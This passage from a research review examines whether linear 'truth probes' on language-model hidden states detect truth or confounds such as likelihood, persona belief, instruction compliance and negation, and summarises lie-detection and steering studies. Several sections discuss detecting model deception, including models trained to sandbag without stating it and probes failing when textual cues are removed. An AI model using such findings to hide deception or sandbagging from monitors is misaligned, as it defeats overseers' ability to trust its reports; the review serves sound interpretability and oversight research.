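von Klinski and colleagues reversed the relation between likelihood and truth inside the prompt. In their likelihood test, the prompt contains a quiz about simple facts, such as whether 7 is a prime number. It shows replies to 16 earlier questions, 14 of them false in the example that the paper prints, and awards one point for each false reply and none for a true one. A new question follows, and the researchers score the probe on both a true and a false reply to it. With 100 such questions, Llama 3.3 70B always gave the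 false reply the higher probability. The average surprisal was 0.001 for the false replies and 4.383 for the true ones, so a detector of likelihood alone would have an AUROC of about 0.

They tested one probe of their own and eight from earlier work, including one in two versions. The plain facts in the table are Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish translations, and the negations of those statements. All figures are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

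| Training data | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance | Both replies under a persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| Plain facts as replies in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.824 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
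| Role-play with a reason to deceive or to be truthful | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.325 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.655 |
| Plain facts in a chat, plus forced wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

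Both probes trained on plain facts and the "Did you lie?" probe passed the likelihood test almost perfectly. The other six earlier probes scored between 0.399 and 0.791. No score is near 0, so none of the probes detects likelihood alone, but likelihood may well have influenced some of them.

A probe could pass this test even if the model didn't know the answers. The prompt states the correct answer to each question just before the reply, so that the scoring makes sense, and the probe could be detecting whether the reply agrees with that statement.

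The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on data in which truth conflicts with both likelihood and compliance, so its perfect scores on the tests of those two conflicts are unsurprising. Its score on the persona-belief test is somewhat more informative, because its training data contained no personas.

### Other properties that accompany truth

In the persona-belief test, the prompt tells the model to play someone with a private false belief. Nora, for example, thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, and the prompt says her reply may agree or disagree with this belief. A probe that tracks what the current character believes will score a reply of 13 above a reply of 42. The probes trained on plain facts did only moderately well (0.621 and 0.791). Four of the other earlier probes scored 0.993 or more, including two that had been mediocre on likelihood.

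The earlier probes did far worse on the compliance test, where false answers obey an instruction about brackets and true answers disobey it. Seven of the nine scored 0.170 or less, so they ranked nearly all the false answers above the true ones. One probe scored 0.956, but its rankings are reversed on several other tests, including persona belief, where it scored 0.000.

Both plain-fact probes failed this test, although they passed the one for likelihood. Likelihood is a poor explanation for the failure. The obedient answer is probably the likelier one, since it begins with the bracket the prompt asked for, but these probes did not track likelihood in the earlier test. A preference for one kind of bracket doesn't explain the failure either, because the test requires square brackets in some prompts and round ones in others. The probes may detect whether a reply is right in a broader sense.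 For example, "(13)" gives the correct sum of 7 and 6, but it is a bad response to someone who asked for square brackets.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether such problems matter for more natural falsehoods by collecting replies from models playing 15 characters whose views contradict the facts. These include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For each of 1,486 yes/no questions, they paired the character's false reply with the true reply the same model gives as an ordinary assistant.

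When each reply stayed with its own prompt, six of the nine earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. Averaged over the characters, the true reply had the higher mean log-likelihood in 83.1% of pairs. Choosing the likelier reply would therefore have worked nearly as well, though the figures are not quite comparable because an AUROC also compares replies to different questions. The prompt alone was also enough to tell which reply was false.

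Putting both replies after the character's prompt removes the second cue and reverses the first, since the character's false reply is now the more likely one. It also reverses compliance. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and one of the probes trained with honesty instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438 (last column of the table). The fact that the model would not have produced the true reply in that context does not seem to explain the drop, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both replies after the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the false reply was equally out of place.

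The three targeted tests don't fully predict these results. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt had the lowest score of any probe on compliance (0.032) but the highest of the earlier probes under the persona prompts (0.901). In Gemma 4 31B, a newer model from Google, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the persona prompts. Something the three tests don't cover must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find.

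Probes trained on the same data can also perform differently in different models. On the likelihood test, the simpler plain-fact probe scored 0.982 in Llama and 0.956 in Gemma 3 27B but only 0.592 in Gemma 4. The chat version scored 0.836 in Gemma 3 and 0.999 in Gemma 4, and its persona belief score was 0.000 in one Gemma model and 1.000 in the other. Researchers who report that a probe doesn't just track text likelihood should therefore name the model they tested.

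### Invented cities and drugs

A statement can be unusual without being false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes on claims about made-up places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", a made-up drug called Alostat, and made-up words. No model can have learned whether these claims are true, so the researchers put them in a third class, neither true nor false. A truth probe that detected only surprisal should call nearly all of them false.

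They tested three kinds of probe, trained only to separate true statements from false ones, on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. To let the probes abstain, they added conformal prediction, a method that converts a score into a set of labels that includes the correct one with a chosen probability. A statement counted as neither true nor false if its set contained both labels or no label.

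The probes seldom abstained when they should have, and often confidently classified the invented claims, some as true and others as false. A pure surprisal detector would not be expected to err in both directions, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad didn't measure surprisal, so it may have partly influenced the results. The errors show that a confident score doesn't necessarily mean the model has any information about the claim. Some probes even gave confident scores at words like "the" and "city", before the sentence contained a claim.

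Probes trained on all three classes did much better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third kind of signal, distinct from both truth and falsehood. That signal might be the absence of knowledge, but it could also be just the unfamiliarity of the names. "Staakess" doesn't appear in a model's training data, so a classifier given only each name's surprisal might separate the invented claims too. Real but obscure facts, which some models know and others don't, would be a better test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts that postdate a model's training.

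They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites. But each direction separates one of the three classes (true, false and invented) from the other two. If the averages of the three classes formed a triangle with equal sides, these directions would be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.5 instead of the −1 of opposite directions. So the result shows that the invented claims don't lie on the line between the true statements and the false ones, but not that separating true from false takes more than one direction when all the statements are about familiar things.

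This result is still relevant to typicality, because it shows that at least this kind of unfamiliarity affects hidden states differently from falsity. If the effects were the same, the invented claims would lie on that line, at the false end or beyond it, but they lie off to one side. Unexpected combinations of familiar names, like "Zagreb" and "Japan", may have a different effect.

### Which training data produce probes that pass

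A large training set doesn't guarantee that a probe will score well. In the comparison by von Klinski and colleagues, the probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt had by far the largest dataset, with 129,776 replies, but scored only 0.639 on likelihood in Llama.

Including statements that the rival explanation would label incorrectly helps more. If the rival explanation is likelihood, negations are useful for this. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved Marks and Tegmark's probes mainly on negated translations. The two plain-fact probes that passed the likelihood test in Llama also had negations in their training data, but they differ from the other probes in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negation.

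The evidence on compliance is cleaner, because von Klinski and colleagues changed the plain-fact probe one step at a time. Moving its input from the last token of the statement to the token that marks the end of the reply raised its score under the persona prompts from 0.607 to 0.898, so the score doesn't depend only on the training data. Presenting the facts as chat replies made little difference to that score (0.885). Neither change helped much with compliance, where the score was still 0.105.

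They then added forced wrong answers to the training data. For example, a prompt might tell the model always to answer "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data label "Yes" as the true answer, even though the prompt calls for "No". This raised the score for compliance from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score under the persona prompts from 0.885 to 0.976. The second improvement is better evidence, because nothing in the training data resembled a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A version restricted to cities and translations did equally well, so the improvement didn't depend on new subject matter.

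Whether the prompt gives away the label during training also matters. The probes trained on opposite instructions, to be honest or to deceive, could partly rely on the instruction. In Llama, two of them fell below 0.5 when both replies followed the same persona prompt. A third, trained on instructions to be honest or untruthful, still scored 0.824 in Llama but fell from 0.982 to 0.201 in Gemma 3. The probe whose training replies shared a prompt scored at least 0.885 in all three models. A shared prompt isn't sufficient, though, since the plain-fact probe for chats also had the same request before every statement and scored 0.215 in Gemma 4.

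Finally, the labels should match what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo", a false statement that a model may have no information about. If a training set contains many such statements, a probe can't use the model's hidden states to separate them by truth, and will instead learn whatever else separates them, which may well be typicality. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this problem in their persona tests by keeping only questions that the model consistently answered correctly as an ordinary assistant.

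Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, whose training data included forced wrong answers, averaged at least 0.900 over the 15 characters in all three models and with both arrangements of the prompts. It did worst on characters from fiction. When both replies followed the prompt for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

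## Do truth probes hold up when wording, negation or context changes?

Truth probes often do not hold up when wording, negation or context changes, but a drop in score can have two causes. If researchers keep a trained probe and change only the test statements, it may fail only because it learned the wrong thing from its training data. If they retrain the probe on the changed statements and it still does badly, the hidden states separate true from false less well, at least in a form the probe can use.

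### Adding "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested truth probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun". The probes were small neural networks trained on hidden states of LLaMA 30B, a model now long obsolete, using Azaria and Mitchell's collection of statements. Probes trained on other topics were 81% to 83% accurate on the original statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on a larger set, which included the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

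Scores below 50% are informative. Suppose a probe is right about 82% of the time on ordinary facts, and half of the negated facts are true.

| What the probe detects | Expected accuracy on negated facts |
|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | About 82% |
| Whether the statement is true and contains no "not" | About 50% |
| Whether the statement would be true without the "not" | About 18% |

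The observed 37% to 41% lies between the last two rows, so the probes seem to have classified many, but not all, of the sentences as if "not" were absent.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. They list many candidates, such as being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is fairly uncontroversial, and among those, the candidates apply to nearly the same statements. Better training data can rule out some candidates, but they doubt it can rule out all of them.

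Likelihood is another possible explanation, because adding "not" changes it so little. BERT, one of the first widely used language models, is an extreme case. *What BERT is not* (2019) reports that both versions of BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in every test item for prompts like "A robin is a", but in none for prompts like "A robin is not a". Marks and Tegmark's negative correlations show that LLaMA-2-70B still had much of this tendency in 2023.

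Truth probes handle negation better in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained four types of probe on ordinary statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negations. With Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on any topic. They beat chance on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. Beating chance, an AUROC of 0.5, is a weak test, but the trend suggests that the earlier failures came partly from the models. The type of probe hardly mattered in the more capable models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a similar trend for detectors of prompted lies, which improved with model capability across 31 open models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

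### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) give a geometric explanation for the failures on negation. They argue that true and false statements differ along two directions. One is the same for all statements, and the other reverses when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two.

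*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses simple formulas for these directions, which show when such a probe will fail. One writes each fact in four forms and averages the hidden states of each form. This gives one truth direction for affirmative statements and one for negated statements:

*a* = μ(true affirmative) − μ(false affirmative)

*n* = μ(true negated) − μ(false negated).

The general direction *g* is what they share, and the polarity-sensitive direction *s* is how they differ:

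*g* = (*a* + *n*) / 2 and *s* = (*a* − *n*) / 2.

It follows that *a* = *g* + *s* and *n* = *g* − *s*. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements uses *a* as its weights. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones exceeds that of the false ones by

*a* · *n* = (*g* + *s*) · (*g* − *s*) = |*g*|² − |*s*|²,

where |*g*| and |*s*| are the lengths of the two directions. If *g* is longer, the probe still tends to rank true negated statements above false ones. If the two are equally long, the averages are the same, and if *s* is longer, the ranking reverses. The same training data can therefore produce a probe that works on negations in one model, fails in another and inverts in a third.

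Training on both affirmative and negated statements fixes this. With equal numbers of each, the difference of means is exactly *g*, because the polarity-sensitive parts cancel. Bürger and colleagues used a classifier that learns both directions. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies that models told in realistic scenarios, which were not in its training data. On those lies, logistic regression was 79% accurate and CCS was 73% accurate.

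The polarity-sensitive direction also has a close connection to typicality.

| Statement | True? | Do the names belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Zagreb is in Croatia | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Zagreb is in Japan | No | No |
| The city of Zagreb is not in Japan | Yes | No |
| The city of Zagreb is not in Croatia | No | Yes |

*s* puts the first and last statements on one side and the middle two on the other, as the last column does. So *s* may encode either how strongly the two names are associated or whether the claim would be true without "not". These four forms can't distinguish the two possibilities. In either case, training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't favor *g* over *s*.

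It is also not certain that *g* represents truth. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether this general direction might be a combination of other features, and so might fail on French text, for example. Bürger replied that they could not rule this out, although the direction had carried over to new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation. Including negations also does not remove every confound. One such probe passed the likelihood test by von Klinski and colleagues but did only moderately well on their persona-belief test and failed their compliance test.

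### Consistency is not enough

CCS does not avoid the problem. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, but many properties besides truth are consistent in this way. With 100 pairs of statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to call one member of each pair true and the other false. All of them satisfy the CCS formula perfectly, but only one is correct. The search result depends on which distinctions are easy to separate in the hidden states.

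Levinstein and Herrmann found that the easiest property for CCS to find could be the presence of the word "not". They ran CCS on pairs of plain statements and their negations, again with LLaMA 30B. The search reached a very low loss, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the guaranteed minimum. At one layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.990 to statements without "not" and 0.012 to statements with it. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both terms of the CCS loss.

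Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average hidden state, but that did not help in this experiment. The published figures come from a small neural network, which can use differences between the groups other than their averages. A linear probe should be much worse at separating the groups, because after the subtraction its average score is the same for both, at least before σ turns the scores into probabilities. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better way of disguising the grammar probably exists. They object more generally that a probe could still learn, for instance, to separate what people commonly believe from what they don't.

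### Typos, word order and translation

Retraining the probes can show whether the hidden states are at fault. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with ten OLMo, Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They made altered versions of four datasets by introducing typos, adding stray punctuation, reordering sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, inserting negations, or machine-translating the text into French or Spanish. For each version, they trained and tested new probes, both linear probes and small neural networks. They also asked the models directly whether each statement was correct.

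With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple facts. AUROC fell as the average perplexity of the altered versions rose, with a slope of −0.43 for the neural network, −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.64 for the model's own answers. It also fell with rising perplexity on the other datasets, most steeply on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. For the neural network on simple facts, the slope was −1.53 with Llama 3.1 70B but −0.07 with Gemma-3 4B, where the standard error was as large as the slope. These comparisons are rough because a slope also depends on how much the alterations raise a model's perplexity. Still, the Gemma result is a reason not to assume that all models are equally fragile.

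Typos, punctuation and altered word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered the AUROC more, although it did not measurably raise perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the two probes, but it made the models' own answers less accurate. This fits the polarity account, because a probe trained and tested only on negated statements can use *n*. Haller and colleagues point out that this also suggests the failures in 2023 came from what the probes had learned and not from the hidden states.

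The study does not show that truth probes detect surprisal. Its perplexity figures are averages over whole datasets, with true and false statements together, but a probe that reads surprisal depends on the difference between the two. Typos might obscure that difference and so lower the probe's score. But they would also lower the score of a probe that reads truth if the model could no longer interpret the statements. Separating these explanations would require a surprisal baseline on every altered version. The original simple facts need one too, because they come from the collection in which Servedio and colleagues found many odd false statements.

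### Brittle knowledge or unreadable text?

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle because it depends on wording close to the training data. Their best argument against a simple lack of knowledge uses the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The probe's AUROC started higher on these questions than on the full set but fell at least as steeply (a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53), so the model's representation of altered questions got worse even when it had answered the originals correctly.

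Another explanation is that the altered text is harder to read. If a typo turns "Zagreb" into "Zgareb", the model gets unfamiliar tokens and may not recognise the city, even though it could still know where Zagreb is. The test with correctly answered questions doesn't rule this out, because the model answered the original wording and might well have failed on the altered one.

The choice of layer could also exaggerate the effect. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for each model on the original text and kept it for the altered versions. A model may need more layers to process a damaged sentence, in which case the truth signal would appear after the probed layer. Question length may also matter, since the slope was −2.04 for world history questions, which are unusually long, and −0.57 for sociology questions, which are short.

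Translation is the best evidence for brittle knowledge, since a French sentence is still a normal sentence. But a translation program can change a statement's meaning and so make its label wrong. The lack of a rise in perplexity is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a model's vocabulary splits foreign words into more tokens, the later tokens are easy to predict and lower the mean surprisal, as the last tokens of "Ouagadougou" do.

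Both explanations probably contribute. Asking the model to restore the original sentence could tell them apart. If it can do so and the probe still fails, the failure wasn't caused by the model being unable to read the altered sentence.

Paraphrases would be a more realistic test than typos, but Haller and colleagues note that they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) does use paraphrases, though it tests a different kind of probe, an "honesty direction" in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original type of question and between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. Since the study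 did not refit the direction on the reworded questions, the result may only show that the direction was specific to the original ones.

### Facts, sums and layers

Changing the task can reduce a probe's accuracy as much as changing the wording. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model, LLaMA-2-7B, directly gave 63% accuracy on those eight. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new types of task to about 70%. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples.

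Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions are reliable mainly when a statement only requires recalling facts. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on three groups of statements. The first group requires recalling one or two facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The second requires counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. The third involves arithmetic with one to three operations.

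In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain city statements worked well on negated and combined statements, but much worse on statements that require counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which a model can check one by one without counting, had an AUROC of just 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was present, but in a form the two-city probe couldn't use. A probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities, but probes did much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still with three.

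Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve these problems. A model of this size may be unable to tell, without writing out the steps, whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) is 13. If so, its activations contain no judgment of the statement's truth for a probe to detect. The harder statements are also longer. The results therefore limit what one can claim about truth directions, but they don't show that a model represents truth differently for hard problems it can solve.

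The results by layer bear more directly on typicality. A probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect from layer 4 of 32 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it did well only from the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for more. If we treat these shares as rough stand-ins for |*s*|² and |*g*|², the difference |*g*|² − |*s*|² is negative at layer 7, about zero at layer 12 and positive later. This matches the observed change from inverted to correct rankings.

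A probe on an early layer may therefore mostly detect whether two names belong together, which is very close to the typicality explanation. Its score on ordinary statements does not reveal this. Poulis and colleagues also conclude that Bürger and colleagues found two equally important directions because they analysed layer 12, which is at a transitional stage. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used the same layer for Llama-3.1-8B, which may be why its probes failed on two of the six topics.

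Reporting only the best of many layers can inflate a probe's score, because the best layer will look good partly by luck. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports an AUROC of 0.938 for a simple truth direction at the best layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. With shuffled labels, the best layer still averaged 0.588, above the 0.5 expected without this selection. The real score is far higher than 0.588, but a best-layer score of 0.6 could be due to chance.

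Even a short instruction can change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. Sturgeon and colleagues had a similar problem with chat formatting. Their probe, trained on plain text, was at chance on chat-formatted statements in layers 24 to 30 of Llama 3.3 70B but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

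### When the context calls for a false answer

A context can also require an answer that isn't true. In the game that Jayabahu designed, a probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either the true answer or the prescribed one. On rival trials the two answers are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

The probe's score of 0.006 in the deceptive Gemma model thus means that it scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu compares this with the polarity account, with allies and rivals in place of affirmative and negated statements, and the prescribed answer in place of the polarity-sensitive direction. The remedy is similar too, since it involves training on both kinds of trial. But this requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have if nobody has yet caught their model lying.

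In this game, the probes trained on ally trials detected the true bit perfectly in earlier layers and inverted only in later ones, where the model prepares its answer. In the work by Poulis and colleagues, negation caused inversion in the early layers instead. The middle layers might avoid both problems, but a game with one-word answers and a set of statements about cities are weak evidence for a general rule.

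Retraining a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 system prompts about how to treat rivals. When he trained a new probe on the ally trials for each prompt, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained under another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986. A low score from a retrained probe is therefore evidence about the hidden states only if the training data include the condition being tested.

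But a fixed probe sometimes does worse than a retrained one. In another version of the game, the prompt doesn't state the bit, and the model has to infer it by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one model, probes from the original game fell to an AUROC of 0.282 on this version, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that factual and non-factual answers can swap sides along a factuality direction during a conversation, such as one about consciousness. Gemma 3 27B's own answers also changed. It got 86.4% of questions about consciousness right with an empty context and 36.4% after that conversation, although it still got 95.0% of general questions right. When a prompt declared an "opposite day", its accuracy on general questions dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%. A premise placed before a statement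 can also shift a probe's output. If a probe inverts in any of these cases, the model may now represent the facts differently, or the probe may always have followed the answer that suited the context.

### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to study whether models come to believe what they say in character. Their 15 characters include historical figures such as Darwin and general types from various periods. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, like "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

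Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the characters' identities in every test, but it hardly changed how the probe scored the characters' false beliefs. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character also had little effect on the scores. They changed more after a more elaborate method of character training, and also after training that caused "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, becomes malicious in general. The table also shows how often the models stood by a false claim when challenged and how often they used it to reason about a later question.

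| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More elaborate character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful examples | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not fully comparable with the others because its probe score comes from statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its other two figures come from a wider range of false statements.

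Sturgeon and colleagues name likelihood as a possible confound, and their figures show a sign of it. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the characters' false beliefs had an average score of 0.43, but only 0.05 of that came from the fine-tuning. They must therefore have scored about 0.38 in the original model, more than a third of the way from false to true. Claims that people once took seriously appear in many old books and histories of science, so the model probably assigns them a higher likelihood than ordinary falsehoods. They are also more plausible, and the probe may be responding to that.

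The small effect of prompting is evidence against the idea that the probe simply detects how likely a statement is in context. A prompt to speak as Darwin should make Darwin's opinions more probable, so such a probe should have given them clearly higher scores. The main experiment is a weak test of this because it presented the statements as the user's words rather than the character's. But the results did not change significantly when Sturgeon and colleagues presented the statements as the model's own words.

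The larger shifts are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, and a model trained to be malicious may well assign a higher probability to the denial of an atrocity. That could raise the probe's score even if the model's representation of truth stayed the same. A more probable claim might also be easier for the model to defend and reason from, so the behavioural results don't show whether its beliefs changed. A simple check would be to compare each statement's surprisal before and after training. If the statements whose surprisal fell most also had the largest increases in probe score, likelihood would be a serious alternative to a change in belief as an explanation.

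### Behaviour that the text gives away

Some probes depend on cues that are visible in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. The text often reveals such behaviour, for example through instructions in the system prompt or mentions in the model's written reasoning. Removing these passages from the probes' input lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

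The study also trained models to behave in these ways without ever putting it into words. On these models, the probe's AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 when the cues were available. For sandbagging it was 0.51, compared with 0.89, which is almost at chance even though the model had learned to sandbag. Such training may also change a model's hidden states in other ways, which could account for part of the drop.

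These are not truth probes, and a short statement about Zagreb contains no text indicating that it is false. The result matters more for probes trained on instructions to lie or on role-play, because the prompt often reveals which replies are false. Researchers should remove the instruction from such data before testing the probe.

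## Does the model use the signal, and does the signal err when the model errs?

When a prompt asks a model whether a statement is true, shifting the model's hidden state along a truth direction usually changes its answer. After researchers train a model on a false claim, truth probes often score that claim as true. Both results suggest that the probes detect something the model relies on. But typicality could explain part of each result, since shifting along a likelihood direction also changes answers, and training on a false claim makes its wording more expected.

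### Adding or erasing a direction

A probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe decodes. For example, a hidden state may contain the length of the last word even if no later layer uses it. A truth signal would at least help a model predict later tokens, as it did in the toy model from *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*.

To test whether a particular model uses such a signal, researchers intervene. They stop the model partway through, alter the hidden state *h*, and let the remaining layers continue from the altered version. If *r* is the truth direction and *r̂* is the same direction scaled to length 1, they can add it with strength α,

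*h*′ = *h* + α*r*,

or erase it,

*h*′ = *h* − (*r̂* · *h*)*r̂*.

After erasure, all statements have the same position along the direction, so later layers can't use it to tell them apart.

A large enough shift in any direction may disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare an intervention's effect with that of an equally large shift in a random direction. Most meaningful directions will pass this test, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to everything the model uses. Comparison with a direction for a rival property, such as likelihood, is a harder test. Even if an intervention has no effect, the model may still use the information, because it may keep a copy at another token or in another direction.

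### Making false statements look true

Marks and Tegmark ran such interventions on LLaMA-2 models in 2023. To find which hidden states mattered, they first used a prompt that gave two labelled examples and then asked about "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced the model's hidden states one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of hidden states had large effects, one at the city's name, one at the end of the statement, and one at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The group at the end of the statement seemed most likely to represent whether the statement was true, so they applied their shifts there.

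The test statements were Spanish translations, such as the false claim that "fruta" means "goat". Let *D* be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). The effect of a shift on false statements is then

effect = (*D*(false, shifted) − *D*(false)) / (*D*(true) − *D*(false)).

An effect of 0 means the answers did not change, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it called true statements true. A corresponding formula measures shifts from true to false.

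| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger" and "smaller", difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger" and "smaller", logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
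| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The probes' accuracy was a poor guide to their causal effect. The probes trained on number comparisons classified these translations very well, but shifting activations along their logistic regression direction in the 13B model had effects of just 0.07 and 0.13.

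Some of the gap between the two methods may be due to the size of the shifts. Marks and Tegmark chose each length so that the shift would give the average false training statement the probe score of the average true one. For the difference of means, that is the whole distance between the averages. For logistic regression, it is only the part of that distance that lies along the probe's direction:

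length of shift = |μ(true) − μ(false)| × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two directions. At 70 degrees, the logistic regression shift is about a third as long.

The likelihood direction did surprisingly well. In the 70B model it was better at making false statements look true (0.68) than a difference-of-means direction trained only on ordinary city statements (0.58), though much worse at making true ones look false (0.27 against 0.89). Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because log probability closely follows truth on these translations. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about whether the model uses likelihood or truth. Negated translations would be a better test, because a closer association between the two words should push the model towards "FALSE", while a stronger truth signal should still push it towards "TRUE".

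The prompt also included a direct question about whether each statement was true. A large effect therefore shows that the direction influences answers to that question, but not that the model uses the direction when it writes an ordinary paragraph about Zagreb.

### From a premise to a hypothesis

A signal that the model uses for reasoning should also affect related statements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with older LLaMA-2 and OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Many of the examples came from school science. For instance, the premise might be that December is during the winter for New York, and the hypothesis that "December" correctly answers a question about when New York has its shortest days. The text called each premise either correct or incorrect.

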